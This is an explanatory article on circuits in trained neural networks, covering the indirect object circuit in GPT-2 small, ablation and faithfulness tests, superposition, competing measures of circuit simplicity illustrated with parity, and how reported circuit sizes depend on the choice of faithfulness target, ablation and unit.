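# Simple and complex circuits in trained neural networks

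## Circuits and how they are found

A circuit is the part of a trained neural network that carries out one behaviour, such as recognising a curve in an image or supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. Circuits range in size from a handful of parts to thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study circuits to work out, from the numbers inside a network, what procedure the network follows. They have to infer the procedure because it came from training and nobody wrote it down.

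### Networks, training and transformers

A neural network is a function built from layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the next layer takes it as input.

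Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples. The gradient shows, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many batches, and nothing in the process favours weights that a person could understand.

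Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the next steps in terms that later work on circuits has largely adopted. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. If r(i) is the stream after layer i, and a(i) and m(i) are the outputs of the layer's two halves, then r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i). A final matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

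The first half of a layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head gives a weight to each token up to the current one, then copies a transformed, weighted mixture of the information at those positions into the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The second half is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which is made of ordinary neurons and works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block.

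Layers only add to the stream, so a component's output can reach every later component directly, not just those in the next layer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 of these connections in GPT-2 small.

### What counts as a circuit

The term "circuit" comes from work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. In one circuit, features for windows and wheels feed a car detector, which responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They often studied circuits with fewer than a dozen features, though they noted that circuits can be much larger. Their best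 evidence that they had understood a circuit came from setting the weights of a curve detector by hand and finding that the copy behaved much like the original.

Research on language models mostly uses a coarser version of the definition, in which the nodes are parts of the network instead of features. A component is any part that an analysis treats as one unit, such as a neuron, an attention head or an MLP block. An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph of components and edges that carries out a particular behaviour. The choice of unit is called the granularity of the analysis, and it affects a circuit's measured size, since one MLP block contains thousands of neurons.

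Some definitions also require the subgraph to be the smallest one that performs the task, but researchers rarely establish this. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically show that a set of components is sufficient, without claiming that no smaller set would be. A published component count is therefore closer to an upper bound on the minimum size than to a measurement of it, and it depends on the method used.

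### An example: who gets the drink?

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how GPT-2 small predicts this word. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the correct name to the other one 99.3% of the time. A model could do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that together implement approximately this procedure.

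They worked backwards from the output. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits, one head at a time, with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. They then looked for the earlier heads that fed those, and repeated the process back towards the input.

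At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads supply the same signal, but they rely on previous token heads, which copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "and". At the second "John", the induction heads match the name to that copy and attend to "and". At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) collect the signal from the second "John" and pass it to the three name mover heads, where it reduces attention to both Johns. The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whichever name they attend to into the output.

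The remaining two classes, negative and backup name mover heads, are more unusual. The two negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, which is the opposite of copying it. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. The eight backup name mover heads do not normally move the name to the output, but they start doing so when an experimenter disables the regular name movers.

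If GPT-2 small relies on detecting the duplicated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues repeated it by adding a sentence in which Mary had a good day, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. Their account also leaves out the MLP blocks, and the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first.

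The labels on heads also deserve some caution. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in another model, Pythia-160M, that earlier work had labelled a previous token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Indirect object identification can be done with far fewer heads than the 26 in GPT-2 small's circuit. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer without MLP blocks only on a symbolic version of the task. With two heads, it reached perfect accuracy. Roughly, one head writes the sum of the two names' vectors and the other writes the correct name's vector minus the incorrect one's, so adding the two outputs cancels the incorrect name. The comparison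 with GPT-2 small is loose, since the training data had only six names and every batch contained all 60 possible sequences. Still, the difference suggests that much of a circuit's size can come from the network around it and from what else that network had to learn.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with something uninformative and seeing how the output changes. Zero is the obvious replacement, but later components may rely on the activation's usual level. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used the average activation over many sentences. The replacement can also come from a corrupted prompt, a sentence that resembles the original but calls for a different answer. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024)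 changed the second half of the example to "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the component's activation, then runs the model on the original prompt with the saved activation substituted in.

The two prompts are almost identical, so the swap changes only the information that distinguishes them. This makes the test precise but limits what it can find. A component that represents only that some name should come next behaves the same way on both prompts, so the experiment does not detect it.

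Ablation can show that a component is necessary, meaning that corrupting it spoils the behaviour, or that a set of components is sufficient, meaning that it produces the behaviour while everything else is corrupt. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example why neither implies the other. Suppose component C fires only when A and B both do. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone in an otherwise corrupted run does not bring it back. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting A alone does no harm because B still activates C, and restoring A alone is enough to recover the behaviour. The backup name movers are an example of the second case. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three regular name movers at once, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, so a test of necessity alone would suggest that the name movers hardly matter.

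For a whole circuit, the standard test is one of sufficiency, and the result is a number called faithfulness. It measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

F = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (full score − corrupted score)

In the running example, the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the intact model scores 4 on the original prompt. With every component corrupted, it scores −4, because "John" now has the higher logit. With the circuit intact and everything else corrupted, it scores 2.4. Then F = (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the lost score, and a value of 1 means it matches the full model. Values above 1 are possible, for instance if the circuit omits heads that lower the logit of the right answer, such as the negative name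 movers.

Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80%, and Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85%. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their 26 heads, but they used a simpler ratio that does not subtract the corrupted score, so their figure is not directly comparable to the others. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) documents that small changes in the ablation method can also shift the score considerably.

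A faithful circuit may still be missing parts. If a model runs two identical mechanisms side by side, a circuit containing only one of them will pass the faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues checked for missing parts in the best-known circuit in a language model, which they had discovered and found to be faithful. They removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compared the two scores. The scores stayed close when the heads were chosen at random. But when they searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 logits, out of an original score of 3.56, so the circuit is incomplete by their own test.

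Running a separate ablation for each of 32,491 edges is slow, and larger models have far more edges. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once. Hanna and colleagues introduced one called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It multiplies the change in activation that corruption would cause along an edge by the gradient, averaged over about five steps between the corrupted and the original input. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to that change. The researcher keeps the highest-ranked edges and then tests that circuit with real ablations. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of locating circuits on a common benchmark, and attribution methods were among the best. They are still approximations. On the indirect object task, EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 in Hanna and colleagues' logit-based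 test, while circuits from actual ablations passed 0.8.

A circuit found in this way is not necessarily specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the components were heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recurred across examples of a task. Li and Subramani consider superposition as one possible explanation.

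### Superposition

Many neurons do not stand for a single feature. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron that detects only cars, whose information the next layer spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They call this arrangement superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many features.

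*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with three colours and two neurons. Red is the pair of activations (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. The reading for a colour is the dot product of the activations with that colour's pair, passed through a ReLU. For pure red, the red reading is 1. For pure green or pure blue, the dot product with red is −1/2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Two neurons can therefore store three colours without error as long as only one colour appears at a time. If red and green appear together, the activations are (1/2, √3/2), and both colours read as 1/2 instead of 1, an error called interference.

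Whether a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions depends on how often the features are active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time. When the features were rarely active, they rarely interfered with one another, and the networks stored the other three as well.

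A circuit's size in features can therefore differ from its size in neurons. In the example, a behaviour that depends only on green needs both neurons, although the first also carries red and blue, and the second also carries blue. In a large network, a behaviour that uses a few features could involve hundreds of neurons, most of which also carry other features.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weak evidence for it, because they also arise in networks with spare capacity, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Some behaviours also have fairly small circuits even when the units are single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a model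 with eight billion weights, makes a verb agree with its subject, and found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness.

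## What makes a circuit simple

A circuit can be simple because it has few parts, such as two hundred neurons in a model with eight billion weights. It can also be simple because it needs few steps in sequence, has a short description, works with small weights, or does something that a much narrower network could do. Circuits often have some of these properties without the others, so readers need to know which property the researchers measured to understand a claim that a circuit is simple.

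### Five measures

Most research on circuits measures simplicity by counting components or edges. This count is the number of things a person has to look at to inspect the circuit by hand.

Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, which is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Steps on separate paths can run at the same time, so a circuit with thousands of parts may still finish in a few steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) break each layer of a network into elementary operations on at most two numbers, such as a single addition, and measure depth in those operations. They point out that it is unclear what a layer is, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a plain matrix multiplication.

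A circuit's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it in an agreed code. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the circuit's function, but no algorithm can calculate this in general. Researchers therefore pick a code that suits their method. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method of searching for the shortest description of the weights a network uses on each input. It notes that this is only a proxy for the shortest description of the computation, for which there is no general measure yet.

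Weight norm is the overall size of the weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. A network can enlarge its outputs by enlarging its weights, so norms can be compared fairly only between circuits with equally large outputs. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit efficient if it needs little norm to produce a logit of a given size. They use this to explain why some networks start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data. Depth complicates the comparison because, in a ReLU network with k layers of weights, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^k. To double the output, the weights must be 41% larger in a two-layer network but only 19% larger in a four-layer one.

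Effective width is the smallest number of hidden units the same architecture would need to compute what the network currently computes. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) uses it in a theory of how networks add units as they train. A unit can be a neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small filter that a network applies across an image). A layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons has an effective width of 1 if the neurons' incoming weights are all positive multiples of one another, because a single neuron could replace them.

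### The parity of ten bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. An XOR gate computes the parity of two bits, since it outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. For ten bits, a circuit can feed the first two into an XOR gate, feed the result and the third bit into another, and continue until it has used every bit. This chain has 9 gates and takes 9 steps. A circuit can also combine the bits in five pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs until one remains. This tree also has 9 gates but takes only 4 steps. Golovnev, Kulikov and Williams (2018) note in *Circuit Depth Reductions* that a function that depends on all n of its inputs needs at least log₂ n steps with two-input gates. For ten bits, that means at least 4.

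The count of 9 applies when XOR gates are available. If only AND gates are available and negations aren't counted, each XOR takes three gates and the total rises to 27. *Simplifier* (Averkov, Emdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the general figures for n inputs as n − 1 with XOR gates and 3(n − 1) without them.

A circuit can also compute parity in two levels, with one AND gate for each odd-parity input string and an OR gate that combines their outputs. Each AND gate must depend on all ten bits. If it left one out, it would also output 1 for the string that differs only in that bit, which has the opposite parity. Each AND gate therefore outputs 1 for exactly one string, and since 512 of the 1,024 strings have odd parity, the circuit needs 512 AND gates.

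To compare description lengths, suppose we write each circuit as a list. The XOR circuits have 19 wires (ten inputs and nine gate outputs), so naming a wire takes 5 bits. There are 16 possible two-input gates, so naming a gate's type takes 4 bits. Each gate has two incoming wires and a type, which makes 14 bits per gate and 126 bits for all nine. In the two-level circuit, each AND gate needs 10 bits to record which inputs to negate.

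| Circuit for the parity of 10 bits | Gates | Steps in sequence | Bits to write it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of XOR gates | 9 | 9 | 126 |
| Tree of XOR gates | 9 | 4 | 126 |
| OR of ANDs | 513 | 2 | 5,120 |

The two-level circuit is the simplest by depth but by far the most complex by the measures in the other two columns. Its low depth depends on very large gates. With only two-input gates, each ten-input AND would take 4 levels and the 512-input OR would take 9, for a total of 13, more than the chain.

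Size and description length also diverge as the string gets longer. A program that counts the 1s and checks whether the total is odd is hardly longer for a million bits than for ten, but the chain grows to 999,999 gates. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, says that the two measures generally differ on tasks where the program's running time is much greater than its length.

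### Parity in a neural network

Neurons add up their inputs, which makes parity easier for them than for AND and OR gates. If every incoming weight is 1, the sum S is the number of 1s in the string, and the network only has to turn 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on into 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Ten ReLU neurons in one hidden layer can do this:

output = ReLU(S) − 2·ReLU(S − 1) + 2·ReLU(S − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(S − 9)

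When S = 3, the output is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. When S = 4, it is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that, for any N, N hidden ReLU neurons are enough to compute the parity of N bits. In that proof, every neuron also receives the same sum.

A network can also implement the OR of ANDs, using one hidden neuron for each of the 512 odd strings. Each neuron gives weight 1 to the bits that are 1 in its string and weight −1 to the others, then subtracts a constant so that it outputs 1 for that string and 0 for every other. The network's output is the sum of the 512 neurons' outputs.

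The counting network and the pattern network both have one hidden layer and give identical outputs. Including the constants, the counting network has a weight norm of about 20.5 and the pattern network one of about 123, so the counting network is about six times as efficient. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules, their depths are 11 and 16, because adding ten numbers in pairs takes four rounds and adding 512 takes nine. Their effective width is the same because it depends only on the architecture and the function, and ten neurons are enough for this function. Measuring only effective width would therefore not show that the pattern network is a list of stored patterns.

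The effective width also depends on the type of neuron. If neurons applied a cosine instead of a ReLU, a single neuron could compute the parity of S, since cos(πS) is 1 when S is even and −1 when S is odd.

### Lookup tables

The pattern network is a lookup table that stores inputs and returns the answer for each. The procedure is very simple, and the same one-line description covers every lookup table, but the contents take up space. In a table for ten-bit parity, each entry needs 10 bits for the string and 1 for the answer, so 100 entries take 1,100 bits and leave 924 of the 1,024 possible strings without an answer.

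Whether a table or a rule is simpler therefore depends on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make the comparison with a two-part code, which adds the length of a hypothesis's description to the length of the data's description once the hypothesis is known. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the input strings, and the sender has to transmit their parities. Listing them takes one bit per string. Sending the XOR circuit takes 126 bits, after which the receiver can work out every parity, so the circuit is the shorter message for 500 strings but not for 50. Marty and colleagues predict that neural networks follow the same trade-off and adopt a more complex feature only once there is enough data for it to shorten the total description. On their partly synthetic benchmark, networks changed features in the same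 order as an ideal compressor.

If gates can have any number of inputs, the depth of a lookup table stays the same as the table grows. Even with two-input gates, a lookup table can compute any function of n bits with depth roughly proportional to n, though it uses exponentially many gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such circuits by defining a network's depth as the smallest depth of any equivalent circuit whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of weights.

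### Simple functions and simple circuits

A function maps inputs to outputs, and a circuit is one way of computing a function. Either can be simple even when the other is complex.

Parity is an irregular function with a small circuit. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes it as, in a sense, the most sensitive Boolean function, because flipping any single bit always flips the output. The answers for similar strings are therefore no guide to the answer for a new one, yet nine gates compute it. Training does not necessarily find a small circuit, however. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), transformers can express parity in principle but consistently have difficulty learning it.

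The opposite case is the function that returns the first bit of the string, which needs only a wire and no gates. But a network could also compute it by storing all 512 strings that begin with 1, with one neuron for each, and would then be as large as the pattern network for parity. Ablation would not reveal that the network is larger than necessary, because removing any one of these neurons makes it wrong on one string, so they all appear necessary.

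Circuits that people design often contain more ordinary kinds of redundancy. Averkov and colleagues show examples with duplicate gates and gates whose output is never used, and their simplification tool shrank circuits in one widely used format by 30% on average. In the extreme case, a large circuit outputs 0 for every input. Recognising such a circuit amounts to solving the satisfiability problem, and no known method does that quickly in every case.

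Each of the five measures can describe either a particular circuit or the simplest circuit that computes the same function. Kolmogorov complexity and effective width are minima by definition. The count of 26 heads in the indirect object circuit, however, describes only the solution GPT-2 small learned.

Proving that a circuit is the smallest possible is also hard. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) gives ReLU networks for the parity of three bits with eight, six and four hidden neurons, but the counting construction needs only three. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports that minimizing the number of neurons is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, so a fast method that always works is unlikely. Logic circuits present the same difficulty, and Averkov and colleagues could not prove that all of their AND-and-NOT circuits were the smallest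 possible, even for functions with three inputs and three outputs.

### Circuit complexity theory and fixed architectures

Circuit complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies these minima for logic circuits. Its two main quantities are size (the number of gates) and depth. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. The answer depends on which gates they allow and on how many inputs a gate may have.

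A counting argument shows that most functions have no small circuit. A circuit with ten inputs and 54 two-input gates has 64 wires, so naming a wire takes 6 bits and describing a gate takes 16. The whole circuit fits into 864 bits, so at most 2^864 functions have circuits of this size. There are 2^1024 functions of ten bits, so almost all of them need more than 54 gates, whereas parity needs only 9. In general, a random function needs on the order of 2^n/n gates, a result that goes back to Claude Shannon in 1949. Proving that any particular function is complex has been far harder. When Golovnev and colleagues wrote in 2018, nobody knew of a function in NP (roughly, the problems whose solutions are easy to check) that provably required even 3.1n gates.

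Theorists have stronger results for circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. *Separating Circuits* (2021) presents Johan Håstad's theorem that a circuit of depth d made of AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least 2^(0.1·n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n bits. The theorem describes how the minimum grows with n and is less informative for small inputs. At depth 2 and ten bits, the formula gives a minimum of 2 gates, far below the true figure. Circuits with majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, avoid this rapid growth because they can count.

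These results are relevant to transformers because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey proofs that a transformer which answers without writing out intermediate steps can do no more than a constant-depth circuit with majority gates, under standard assumptions about numerical precision. Because these proofs cover every possible setting of the weights, they limit what training could produce as inputs get longer, but they cannot show which of two trained circuits is simpler.

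The designer of a logic circuit adds gates or levels when a function needs them, whereas ordinary training changes only a network's weights. GPT-2 small has the same heads and MLP blocks before and after training, and every token passes through all of them, however easy the prediction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, performs at most 4,490 elementary steps in sequence to produce one token at its maximum input length. The figure for the 27B version is 11,662. Both numbers follow from the architecture, so they would be the same if the weights were random.

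Training can change how much of a network's fixed structure a behaviour depends on. Researchers who want to compare trained circuits therefore measure only the subgraph that the behaviour uses. In the indirect object circuit, for example, the longest path passes through only four heads in sequence, although the model has twelve layers.

### Can one measure stand in for another?

Weight norm has an advantage over the other measures because weight decay acts on it directly. If a small norm guaranteed a small circuit or a short description, ordinary training would already favour both. There are theorems in this direction, but each is far from practice.

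Jacot studied residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer. He proved that a weighted form of the norm tracks the size of the smallest logic circuit that approximates the same function, but only up to squaring. If the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising the norm guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates, ignoring constants.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a tighter result for networks that apply the same layer in a loop and store each weight with a fixed number of bits. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest weight norm of any such network that computes it approaches K / log₂ K, in suitable units, as K grows. The logarithm appears because a non-zero weight carries information mainly through its position, and specifying a position takes about log₂ K bits. The theorem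 requires a looped network that can run any program, which an ordinary transformer cannot do in a single pass. It also doesn't establish whether gradient descent reaches the smallest norm.

Experiments suggest that the norm of a network's weights sometimes does not reflect what the task requires. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers from random weights of different sizes, using plain gradient descent with a low learning rate. In one set of runs, all the networks exceeded 99.5% accuracy on the training data, but those that started with larger weights also finished with larger weights. The data and architecture were the same, so the differences in norm came from the starting point, not the task. The norm was still related to accuracy on new images, which fell from 85.0% at the smallest starting scale to 58.6% at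 the largest. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, three other training algorithms, the norms moved towards a common range.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open problem whether deep learning minimises any notion of complexity and, if so, whether that notion is Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size, weight norm or something else. For now, each measure has uses and limitations.

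| Measure | Used for | A case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Components or edges | Reporting how much of a model a behaviour depends on | The parity of 10 bits takes 9 gates or 27, depending on which gates are available |
| Depth | Limits on what a model can work out without writing down intermediate steps | A two-level lookup table is shallow however many entries it has |
| Description length | Comparing a rule with a list of stored answers | A short program can stand for a very long computation |
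| Weight norm for a given output | Predicting which of two circuits weight decay favours | After training with a low learning rate, the norm may reflect the initial weights |
| Effective width | Following the stages of training | A 10-neuron counter and a list of 512 stored patterns get the same value |

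## How the measured size of a circuit depends on the method

Most claims that a behaviour has a small circuit are based on the number of components or edges, which looks like the most concrete of the five measures. That number depends on how faithful researchers require the circuit to be, what they replace the parts outside it with, what they count as one part, how they search, and how they treat parts that cancel each other out or take over when others fail. Some of these decisions change the count by a factor of a hundred or more in the same model.

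### The faithfulness target

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether a model with simpler internal representations also has smaller circuits. Elimadi further trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens of web text. The standard version received ordinary training. The robust version received adversarial training, in which the model has to predict the text after an attack shifts the token vectors slightly in the directions that raise the loss most. Both versions still scored the correct name above the other name on more than 99% of indirect object prompts, so a difference in circuit size would not simply reflect a difference in accuracy.

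Elimadi used sparse autoencoders to measure how tidy the representations were. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for a single thing, even where superposition has spread that thing over many neurons. Here the dictionary had 12,288 features for a residual stream of 768 numbers, and about 32 were active at each token. At the words that matter for the indirect object task, 1,612 features were active in the standard model and 1,196 in the robust one, a 26% reduction.

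Elimadi then ranked all 32,491 edges of each model with EAP-IG, kept the top k and recorded the first k that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness target | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a target of 70%, the standard model has the smaller circuit. The two tie at 85%, and at 95% the robust model's circuit is an eighth the size of the standard model's. The model with fewer active features therefore did not have the smaller circuit at every target. The order reverses because the standard model's curve flattens. It reaches 87% with 1,000 edges but only 91% with 8,000. When a target falls on a flat stretch like this, changing it by a few percentage points changes the circuit's size by thousands of edges.

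The counts are also coarse, because Elimadi tried only sixteen values of k, each roughly double the last. A count of 1,000 means that 512 edges were too few and 1,000 were enough. The tie at 85% could therefore hide a real difference, and the standard model's lead at 70% could be small. That lead also reversed with a second training corpus, where the robust model needed 512 edges for 70% and the standard model needed 1,000. The gap at 95% is much better supported. It must be more than fourfold even allowing for the coarse grid, and it reappeared on the second corpus and in all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks. All of these results concern one task in one small model.

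Elimadi considers anything below 85% a partial subgraph rather than a circuit, which would exclude the 70% row from the comparison. But 85% is also a convention, and Tigges and colleagues chose 80%. Adding edges does not always increase faithfulness. With 64 edges or fewer, both models scored below the fully corrupted baseline, probably because the ranking ignores sign and so includes edges that work against the right answer. The robust model's faithfulness also fell from 97% at 2,000 edges to 92% at 4,000.

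### What replaces the missing parts

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* divides an ablation test into six choices: the units the model is divided into, whether to ablate whole nodes or single edges, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same six choices. For the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, the published faithfulness of 87% rises above 100% under some choices and drops below 0% under others. If circuit size is defined as the size of the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness, it also depends on these choices.

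The paper shows how an edge can enter or leave a circuit in this way, using a tiny transformer that a compiler produced from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One edge carries information from the input to an attention head, which uses only each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zeros removes the positions, so the edge has to be included. The paper concludes that a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation.

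Small circuits may be especially sensitive to the choice of replacement activations, because testing them means ablating nearly everything else. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to have smaller circuits, used activations from corrupted prompts as replacements when building a 64-edge circuit for completing code documentation in Gemma-3-1B. It reports that the circuit scored zero when averages were used instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used averages, and it reports that even one part of a stricter test was much harder to pass.

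Researchers also do not always test the exact circuit they report. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. On a copying task, this looser test gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher than a test that kept only the listed edges. A reported circuit can therefore have far fewer edges than the one that produced the score.

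### Heads, blocks or neurons

Li and Subramani tested how the choice of units affects circuits while keeping the prompts, models and search methods the same. Their six tasks ranged from addition and Boolean logic to multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared for at least half of the examples. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons. A model therefore seems to have one stable circuit per task when measured in coarse units, but to use a largely different set of neurons for each example.

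Unlike the circuits of heads and blocks, however, the neuron circuits were specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing the neuron circuits of other tasks. Indirect object identification was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

Much of the stability of the coarse circuits comes from MLP blocks that appear in every task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 of about 700 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The model has only 28 MLP blocks, so those 14 contain half of its MLP neurons. Li and Subramani think that the blocks may do general work that any task requires. If so, we would learn almost nothing about a behaviour from the fact that it uses 17 components.

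Low reuse also means that a neuron circuit for a whole task has no obvious size. Almost no neurons appear in at least 85% of examples, but including every neuron that appears even once makes the circuit far larger than what the model uses on any single example. Features from sparse autoencoders do not solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

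The measured size of a circuit also depends on which numbers are counted as neurons. An MLP block expands the residual stream into a longer list of activations, applies a nonlinear function to each, and then projects the result back down to the width of the stream. Earlier comparisons counted the numbers after this projection as neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before it instead, circuits for subject-verb agreement shrank by a factor of about 100. They suggest that the nonlinear function makes single activations more likely to carry meaning because it acts on each one separately, and that nothing comparable singles out the individual numbers in the output.

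These circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by switching the attribution method from integrated gradients to relevance patching (RelP), which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed at their current values and needs only one backward pass. The model stayed the same, so the whole reduction came from choosing different numbers to count and ranking them better. This matters for the argument about superposition because large neuron circuits had been one reason to think that neurons were the wrong unit.

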